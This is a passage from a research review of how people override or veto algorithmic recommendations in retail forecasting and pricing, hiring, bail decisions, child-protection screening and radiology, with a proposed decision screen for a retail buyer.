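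This strange pattern could have a good reason. At 80%, the software may already account for the ordinary risks that worry her. If she still has doubts at 90%, she is more likely to know about something not included in the estimate, such as a planned road closure. She could discover this pattern only by keeping careful records, and most people would instead act on their doubts at 80% and defer to the software at 90%.

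They propose fixing this by recalibrating the forecast separately for each level of the person's own confidence. When the buyer is doubtful, the screen would show 60% in place of 90%, and 78% in place of 80%. When she is confident, it would show 97.5% in place of 90%, and 82% in place of 80%. A higher number would then always mean a better proposal, and she would get the full 920 by approving every proposal shown above 75%.

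An automatic cut-off at 75% on the adjusted forecast would produce the same decisions, so the chain needs her opinion but not her final choice. The method also requires outcomes for the proposals she doubts, so the chain would have to run some of them anyway. At one proposal a week, collecting 200 would take almost four years. The method suits decisions about single orders much better than decisions about whole policies.

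Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in existing data from 471 Americans who had done four tasks, such as dating paintings or spotting sarcasm, with advice from a classifier. People did better with the advice than alone on all four tasks, but they beat the classifier on only one, naming the city in a photograph. This was also the task in which the classifier's confidence fitted best with theirs. That's weak evidence, because the four tasks differ in many other ways.

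*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the four groups. In one of these three, the researchers chose the visible cards so that, at any given AI confidence, people tended to feel surer of red when red was less likely.

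This group did worst. Among people whose first guess was wrong, the two groups with better-fitting confidence ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups had seen differently selected cards, so they differed in their own information as well as in how well the confidence fit. The fourth group tests the remedy more cleanly, because it saw cards selected in the same misleading way but had a recalibrated AI. Recalibration raised the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for that increase was strong among people who had started with the right guess and weak among the rest.

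The remedy may have helped only slightly because it reduced the largest contradiction between the two sets of confidence figures only from 20 percentage points to 12. The researchers expect finer adjustment or more data to help further. Until someone shows a larger gain, a chain with few proposals has little reason to build the remedy.

### A screen for the head buyer

These findings suggest a screen in two steps. First, the buyer sees what the new policy would change and answers two questions. Only then does she see the estimate. All figures are invented:

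| What the buyer sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| **Step 1.** The ten orders on which the new policy and the current rule differ most, by money at stake | Amitai and Amir found that disagreements help people pick the better agent; ranking them by money is untested |
| "Do you know of anything next week that isn't in our records, such as a road closure or a local event?" | In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people with little extra knowledge added nothing; this wording is untested |
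| "How likely is this policy to beat the current rule?" | Judging first reduced overreliance in *To Trust or to Think* |
| **Step 2.** Estimated gain: €3,000 a week. Chance of any gain: 8 in 10 | A forecast for each case helped the pilots studied by McGuirl and Sarter |
| 80% interval: a loss of €1,500 to a gain of €7,500 | Not tested in these studies |
| Based on 1,200 weekly shop records, worth about 310 for this policy. Of 20 earlier policies that ran with a similar forecast, 15 gained | Participants wanted real records as well as estimates, but related records didn't improve predictions for Sheidlower and colleagues |
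| Unlike past data: 6% of orders, mostly chilled food in the two newest shops | People overlooked missing situations in the Pong study by Huang and colleagues; a warning like this is untested |
| If you veto: the current rule stays and should earn €400,000 next week, against €403,000 for the new policy | Low confidence is useful only if the alternative is better, as the income experiment showed; displaying the fallback is untested |

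The screen uses no labels like "very good" and no praise for the software, because the students in the radar experiment deferred more to a program described as advanced. It shows both the chance and the average gain because either can mislead by itself. This policy has a wide range of possible results, so the average gain is the better guide and the screen leaves out the break-even chance.

Because forecasts go out of date, the screen should also give the date of the estimate and the conditions under which the approval expires.

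The question about next week is the most important item on the screen, because the software can't produce the answer. It should cover consequences as well as events. After watching a robot put soup cans on a shelf, one of Sheidlower's participants worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor at home. A success rate doesn't include how much damage a failure would do in that particular kitchen, which the owner can judge better than the robot can.

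Suppose the buyer answers that the road outside four of the shops will be closed, and that she expects the new policy to waste €4,500 more fresh food there than the current rule would. That turns an estimated gain of €3,000 into a loss of €1,500, so she should veto the policy. If she can veto it for those four shops alone, the other 46 keep about €2,760 of the gain, assuming it is spread evenly. If she has nothing to add, the chain can use the automatic cut-off.

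## What overrides achieve in forecasting, retail and hiring

Many companies let staff override the forecasts, orders and prices that software produces. A retail chain that asks its buyer what she knows about next week, for example, assumes that the benefit of her knowledge will outweigh the harm from her mistakes.

Almost all the evidence concerns people who could replace the software's number with their own. Replacing a number is harder than vetoing it, because they also had to find a better one.

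### Changes to demand forecasts

Companies with thousands of products often forecast the demand for each with a simple statistical program. Staff from sales, marketing and production then meet and change the forecasts they disagree with, perhaps because they know about a coming promotion. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) examined 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers made monthly forecasts and changed between 61% and 92% of them. The retailer made weekly forecasts and changed about 10%.

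Nobody chose at random which forecasts to change, but this matters less than usual. The records contained both the program's forecast and the staff's, and customers presumably bought much the same amount whichever one the company used. The researchers could therefore score both against the same sales. Leaving out the most extreme cases, the average errors as a percentage of actual sales were:

| Forecasts that staff changed | Program's forecast | Staff's forecast | Last period's sales |
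|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

Staff did well when they lowered a forecast and badly when they raised one. Half of the retailer's upward changes went in the wrong direction, compared with a fifth of its downward ones. The published version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), also found that upward changes were much less likely to help, and attributed this to optimism.

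The averages make upward changes look worse than they were. If a company forecasts 100 and sells 20, the error is 400% of sales, but if it forecasts 20 and sells 100, the error is 80%. A few extreme upward changes can therefore dominate the average. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%. The retailer's raised it from 21.2% to 43.2%, but its staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. Some of their apparent optimism may have been a deliberate allowance to avoid running out of stock.

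Larger changes went in the right direction more often than smaller ones. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and colleagues think staff make large changes only when they trust their information. The researchers also tested a ban on small changes by cancelling the smaller half in data they had set aside. The average error rose in three of the four groups and barely fell in the fourth. A small change in the right direction still helps a little, and the worst mistakes were large changes.

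Cancelling all the upward changes would have worked much better. In the same test data, it would have cut the average error on those forecasts from 42.5% to 32.3% for the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 30.3% for the retailer. The manufacturers' median error would have barely changed, so most of their gain would have come from avoiding a few very inaccurate forecasts.

The last column of the table shows a crude forecast that repeats the previous period's sales. The manufacturers' staff easily beat it when they lowered a forecast. The retailer's staff did worse than it whether they raised or lowered a forecast, so their downward changes improved on the program's forecasts only because those were so poor.

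### Orders for supermarkets and spare-parts shops

Store managers sometimes change an order because the software leaves out work that the store has to do. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied a supermarket chain whose managers could change the software's proposed orders. Across 19,417 product-store combinations in five stores, managers consistently moved orders from the busiest days to quieter ones. The software did not account for the work of handling deliveries in the store, which the managers had to organise.

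This was an observational study, and the researchers had to infer the managers' reasons from the kinds of products whose orders they moved. They still used the managers' changes to work out how to improve the software. Handling costs change little from week to week, so once the software includes them, the managers no longer have to correct for them.

Knowledge about a new product is harder to build into a tool. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

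A plausible reason is that a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. After ten years of steady sales, the history probably contains most of what the merchant knows. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a retailer could allow overrides only for growing products, without having to judge each merchant or override.

### Price cuts at Zalando

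The online fashion retailer Zalando uses software to set a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can override the software only by choosing a larger discount. They may notice a change in fashion before it affects sales, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the software can adapt to each market. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) found that the managers' overrides affected 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue, but only 7% of profit.

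The researchers, most of whom worked at Zalando, blocked the managers' discounts for randomly chosen groups of products. In the first experiment, which covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, the managers didn't know their discounts were being blocked. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the half of the discounts that looked worst in advance. They ranked the discounts by comparing the profit margin the software predicted at its own price with the one it predicted at the manager's price.

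Blocking these discounts for 15 days raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because the products had been earning so little. When the researchers split the products into two groups by predicted quality, one group was losing money overall with the managers' discounts in place.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. On average, this had no significant effect on profit, but blocking the half of overrides rated better by the same prediction reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit, but that result could have been chance.

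Surprisingly, the software could pick out the good overrides even though it has no data on trends that only the manager has noticed. Perhaps when the software predicts that the two prices will do about equally well, a little private knowledge is enough to make the manager's price better.

Huelden and colleagues suggest another explanation. Zalando limits how far its software can change a price in one week, but managers can exceed this limit, so some of their best discounts may be ones the software would have chosen if allowed. In that case, Zalando could get some of the benefit without overrides by relaxing the limit for those products.

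Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happened to the clothes that didn't sell at the higher prices. If Zalando later had to sell them at a large loss, blocking the discounts would look less attractive.

Zalando also has something close to a pure veto, which the experiments didn't test. Pricing managers in each country approve or reject the category managers' discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's limits, so they may approve a batch that contains many bad discounts.

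### Managers who kept to the old rule at Zara

The fashion chain Zara used software to recommend price cuts during its end-of-season sales, but a manager for each country set the final price. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised sale revenue by 5.8%. After the wider rollout, managers still often ignored its recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed 374,366 pricing decisions from seven sales periods between 2010 and 2013. In the first period, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%.

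Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. Before they had the software, managers had usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold.

The managers seem to have kept to their old rule. Managers of Zara-owned stores were 0.9 percentage points more likely to deviate for each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sales. Their pay rose with revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to put clearing stock ahead of revenue.

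Zara then added a measure of the sale's revenue to the screen, which had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. A year later, it added the manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison. After that change, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara-owned stores.

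People may therefore need something to compare a number with before it affects their decision. This gives some support for showing a buyer the current rule's expected earnings next to the forecast for the new policy.

Among Zara's franchise managers, adherence to the software rose by 15.3 points in the quarter who had followed it least and fell by 4.7 points in the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. The comparison also isn't a randomised test, because Zara introduced each change everywhere at once.

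The study also can't establish how much revenue each override cost, because Zara knows what it earned at the manager's price but not what it would have earned at the recommended one. The pilot is the best evidence that the recommendations were good, but it covered only two countries and took place before most managers had used the software.

### Hiring against a test score

A manager who interviews an applicant may learn something that a written test can't measure. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined how much this helps at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

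After employers introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But managers who often hired against the ratings hired people who left sooner, even when choosing from similar applicants. If managers had mostly used the interview to spot good people whom the test had missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

Where the researchers had data on output, they found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster. They checked because a manager might reasonably pick a fast worker who will leave early.

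A firm also can't observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers partly got around this by studying green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants the managers had preferred. This is still a comparison of averages, and managers weren't randomly assigned more or less freedom, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

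### Why people override

People often override software because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's results chose it less often, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

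*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. The size of the change they could make made little difference.

A retail chain whose software chooses orders better than its buyer does could let her change any order by up to 5%. This would limit the damage she can do and may make her more willing to accept the rest of the policy. But the 5% limit would also stop her from halving an order when the road to a shop is closed, so the chain would still need a way for her to stop a large mistake.

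Someone with useful knowledge can also use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own prediction with the software's:

$$\text{final} = w \times \text{own} + (1-w) \times \text{software's}$$

They use roughly the same weight *w* every time, whether or not they know something that the software doesn't. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 crates every week. In an ordinary week, the shop sells 100, but the buyer guesses 120. One week in ten the road is closed, and she correctly predicts that the shop will sell only 60. With *w* at one half, her final forecasts are 110 and 80:

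| | Error in an ordinary week | Error when the road is closed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Buyer averages every week | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Buyer overrides only for closures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She does worse than the software alone, even though her knowledge is perfect in the weeks when it matters. She adjusts too little when she knows about the closure and too much when she has no special information.

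In an online experiment where participants predicted the demand for 20 products, this habit raised the error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants what information the algorithm used, and the error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and the error fell by 34%. These were short tasks, and a habit that a buyer has had for years may be harder to change.

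A retail chain can also ask the person reviewing a forecast how much the algorithm should adjust it for information only she has. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They prove in a simplified model that it leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because people's answers contain random errors.

Suppose the buyer's estimate of normal sales is typically off by 20 crates, the software's is off by 10, and her estimate of the effect of a road closure is off by 8. If the errors are unrelated, a forecast she makes alone will typically be off by about 22 crates ($\sqrt{20^2 + 8^2}$). If she leaves normal sales to the software and adjusts its forecast only for the closure, the result will typically be off by about 13 ($\sqrt{10^2 + 8^2}$).

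Staff can also correct the forecast's inputs. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested this in a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. If a merchant corrects an input, the software can recalculate each order, so she doesn't have to supply the final quantities herself.

A person may also override because she is overconfident. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and less because they distrusted the AI. If the same is true of the buyer, the chain could show her how often her past objections turned out to be right. This may help more than telling her how accurate the software is.

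In that experiment, the best results came when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the uncertain ones. People also saw the AI's predictions for their cases, but this added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

### When an override helps

The studies differ in what people knew, how strong the comparison was, and what they were allowed to do:

| Study | What the person knew | Comparison | Power to override | Result |
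|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fildes and colleagues | Promotions, weather and other events | Not randomised, but both forecasts scored on the same sales | Could change the forecast | Downward changes helped; upward ones often hurt |
| Van Donselaar and colleagues | Work involved in handling deliveries | Not randomised | Could change the order | Showed how to improve the software |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Probably more than the tool about growing products | Field experiment | Could override the tool's decision | Lower profit overall; better on growing products |
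| Huelden and colleagues | Changes in fashion | Randomised | Could only lower the price | No clear effect on profit overall; the better half helped |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | No clear advantage found | Not randomised | Could change the price | Managers often followed their old rule |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Impressions from interviews | Not randomised | Could hire another applicant | People left sooner |

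The hiring managers had met the applicants and still did worse than the test, so extra knowledge wasn't enough to make an override help. Successful overrides more often filled a specific gap in the software, such as the cost of handling deliveries or a short sales history. When people followed a general impression or an old habit, they did no better than the software and often did worse.

In several of these companies, a simple rule could have separated many of the good overrides from the bad ones. The rule would have used the direction of the change for forecasts, the age of the product for car parts, and the predicted margin at Zalando. A company could therefore block the kinds of override that usually fail and allow the rest. It should test the rule on different records from the ones it used to choose the rule.

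None of these studies measured what happens when people can only refuse, but there is a hint in the forecasting data. If the retailer's staff had replaced the program's forecasts with the last period's sales whenever they wanted a lower number, the average error on those forecasts would have fallen from 40.9% to 24.5%. The staff's own numbers reduced it to 28.5%. If they had done the same whenever they wanted a higher number, the error would have fallen from 32.1% to 27.6%, while their own numbers raised it to 64.9%.

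The same replacement would have reduced the average error by only about two points on the forecasts that the retailer's staff left alone. The staff were therefore fairly good at noticing which forecasts to distrust but much worse at finding a better number, so a veto with a simple fallback would have been an improvement.

The same restriction would have made the manufacturers' forecasts less accurate. When staff lowered a forecast, their numbers had an average error of 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for using last month's sales. A company can find out whether the restriction would help by recording the software's, the person's and the fallback's numbers for every decision where it can score all three against the same result.

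## What overrides achieve in courts, child protection and medicine

A manager who sets a bad discount at Zalando loses the company money, but a judge who wrongly overrides a risk score may jail someone needlessly or release a defendant who hurts a stranger. These two mistakes harm different people, who did not choose the arrangement, so it is hard to say how many needless detentions one prevented assault is worth. The best studies avoid the question by holding one kind of decision constant and counting the other.

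### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 such cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

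Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The tool that produced the report adds up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

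Defendants released by a lenient judge will commit more misconduct in total than those released by a strict one, even if both judges are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% the tool scored lowest. This is the same test as the one using the shop chain's automatic cut-off.

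The tool would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers drew a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how everyone below that score would have behaved if released.

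At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again. Strangely, the estimated rate if the court had released everybody is lower, at 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of the people they detained would have misbehaved. If we count detention as a veto on release, the judges had a hit rate of about 10% and a false-veto rate of about 18%, which is worse than detaining people at random. The estimate is noisy, however. If the true rate with everybody released were 16.7%, two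 standard errors higher, the judges' hit rate would be 21% and their false-veto rate 16%, slightly better than chance.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. They ran these checks because the judges might have cared more about violence than about missed court dates. They also compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm than the court's points system, and 95% of the judges did worse than that algorithm.

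### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges beat the tool, and this wasn't just luck. A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had about the same experience, politics and demographics as the others. The only clear difference in background was police work, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

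The better judges differed from the weaker ones in using facts that the tool ignores. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone. If the judges had followed these predictions mechanically, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones. The weaker judges' decisions were worse than predicted, so whatever they added case by case was mostly noise.

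Some of that noise can be identified. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted much. They were more lenient than the better judges when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors predicted misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often imposed conditions such as addiction treatment.

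The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. Across all the judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

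Estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to reliably identify the better judges and let only them override. The "high-skill" group in these comparisons contains every judge except those estimated to be worse than the tool with at least 90% probability, so it probably includes some who are no better than the tool. A court could more safely address the reasons for bad overrides, for instance by telling judges that a missing telephone number is a weak predictor of risk.

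Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior shortly after the vote.

### Judges with other aims, and judges who need cover

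A judge's legal aim in a bail hearing is narrow enough to measure, but judges may weigh several aims in sentencing, so a departure from the risk score may be deliberate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when courts gave judges a prediction of future offending before felony sentencing.

The judges did respond to the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. In a 2019 talk at Harvard Kennedy School, Doleac reported that a score just above the "low-risk" cut-off raised the chance of going to prison or jail by 6 to 7 percentage points. But the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to an earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's study, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

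Part of the reason is that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. That leniency is a mistake if the only goal is to prevent crime, but many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, and a judge who agrees will depart from the score on purpose. A study that counts only reoffending would record her considered judgement as a false approval. A shop chain could make the same error if it measured its buyer's vetoes by profit after also telling her to keep the village shops stocked.

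A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the judge any new facts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that if the defendant later commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation is easier to defend than one who acted alone.

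The protection from blame that a lenient recommendation gives judges works badly if they rely on it more readily for some people than for others. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. An owner who wants an honest veto should therefore consider what happens to a reviewer after a wrong approval and after a wrong veto, because a reviewer who can get into trouble only for approving will veto too much.

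### A faulty score at a child-protection hotline

The most encouraging evidence for overrides comes from a software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016. The tool helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. It uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in foster care is high enough, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

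For a while, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history didn't exist. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

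The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports for which investigation should have been mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They didn't follow it blindly either. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Of the families they then visited, social workers opened a case for more than half in the first group and 15% in the second. Even when the fault lowered the foster-care score by more than 12 points, workers investigated the reports that should have been marked for mandatory investigation about as often as if the screen had shown them correctly.

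Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the false alarms and somewhat less than 34% of the correct scores. The difference is modest, and many of the scores they overrode were correct.

The workers may have "caught the errors" without noticing anything wrong with the score. They had the call itself and the county's full records, which still contained the correct history. A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated families with a worse history more often, so her decisions would have matched the true score better than the displayed one. The study shows only that the workers kept using their own sources and that this protected families when the score failed.

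De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the records and time to read them were essential. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. As with Bainbridge's former manual operators, it's unclear whether people who start with the tool will have the same skill. The tool gave only a number, with no explanation. If it had listed the family's history, including the zeros, the workers might have spotted the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

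### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Two groups of researchers have asked whether people make such a tool fairer or less fair. Cheng and colleagues studied the same county in 2022 and concluded that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities. The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the whole analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, give the new figures for the share of children whose reports led to an investigation:

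| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (every high-risk score) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions produced a smaller gap than investigating every child with a high score would have, but the county never used that policy. The gap in the workers' own decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced. The hypothetical policy is still the right comparison for someone deciding whether to let the tool act alone.

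Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating about 59% of the Black and white children in the data, compared with the 47% that workers investigated. A fairer comparison would hold the total constant, as the bail study did. By a rough calculation from the published figures, investigating only the children with a "mandatory" label would cover about 27% of the Black and white children and leave a gap of 11.7 points. The tool's gap was therefore wider than the workers' at both the higher and the lower rate of investigation.

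Whether the workers were more accurate than the tool is unknown. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, but with the corrected data the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from this comparison. They point out that "right" here means agreeing with the outcomes the tool predicts, which the workers weren't trying to predict, and that an investigation can change those outcomes.

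*Better Together* (2025), a more recent field experiment in child protection, found that a risk score can also moderate workers' decisions. Some workers had access to the score and others didn't, and access reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. The likely reason is that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype. Workers and a score could each moderate the other's bias in the same office, because they can be biased about different families.

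### Radiologists with a second reading

Chest X-rays allow a much cleaner test, because researchers can show the same image with and without AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed patients from a pool of 324 old cases. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probability for each abnormality, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The correct answer was the average judgement of five senior chest specialists.

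The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier, so the results concern tools of that time. It was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. After seeing 50 examples of its output, only 16% of them considered it inaccurate.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. It also slowed the radiologists by about 4%. Access to clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

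Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's prediction helped radiologists when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, but they did worse with it when the probability was intermediate. They also did worse with it when they had been confident on their own that nothing was wrong.

The researchers explain this with a simple model of how people combine two opinions:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = b\,E_{\text{AI}} + d\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

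Here *p* is the radiologist's estimate before and after she sees the AI's prediction, and *E*<sub>AI</sub> is the strength of the AI's evidence. A radiologist who combined the two perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

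Suppose 20% of such patients have an abnormality, the radiologist puts the chance at 10%, and the AI predicts 40%. She takes the prediction as a warning because it is higher than 20%, and with the weights above, her estimate rises to about 16%. But the AI's prediction may reflect only a faint shadow that she has already examined and dismissed, in which case it adds no information and she should stay at 10%. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates, although the best adjustment was on average downward.

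Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a person worse off, because she still moves in the right direction, but counting the same evidence twice can. Anyone who reviews a proposal using both a quality estimate and the data behind it runs this risk. If the shop's buyer sees weak sales in the records and then a low forecast, she may think two sources agree, even though the forecast was based on those same sales.

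Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI did better by itself when its prediction confidently ruled something out, and people did better when its prediction was uncertain. The fact-checking experiment by two of the same researchers supported the same division of labour.

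A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's separate reading still did better than the AI alone, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.85. A hospital could get some of that gain by recording the radiologist's opinion first and then combining it with the AI's prediction by formula, as long as radiologists don't start adjusting their answers to steer the result.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

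Prescribing software checks the doctor's decision, rather than the doctor checking the software's. It warns the doctor about an allergy, an interaction between two drugs or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor may dismiss the warning. Doctors commonly dismiss more than half of these alerts, and in some hospitals more than nine in ten. When experts later reviewed the patients' records, the share of dismissals they considered appropriate varied widely by type of alert.

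A high share of appropriate dismissals doesn't show that letting doctors dismiss alerts is safe. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts, and 50 of them warn of a real danger. A doctor dismisses 880 of the 950 false alarms and 20 of the 50 real warnings. Although 98% of her dismissals are appropriate, she has ignored 40% of the real dangers. Her dismissals are better than obeying every alert only if ignoring a real danger does less than 44 times as much harm as obeying a false alarm.

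Deciding whether to follow a treatment guideline is a similar choice. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no basis in measurable differences between patients. But in another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, possibly because they knew more.

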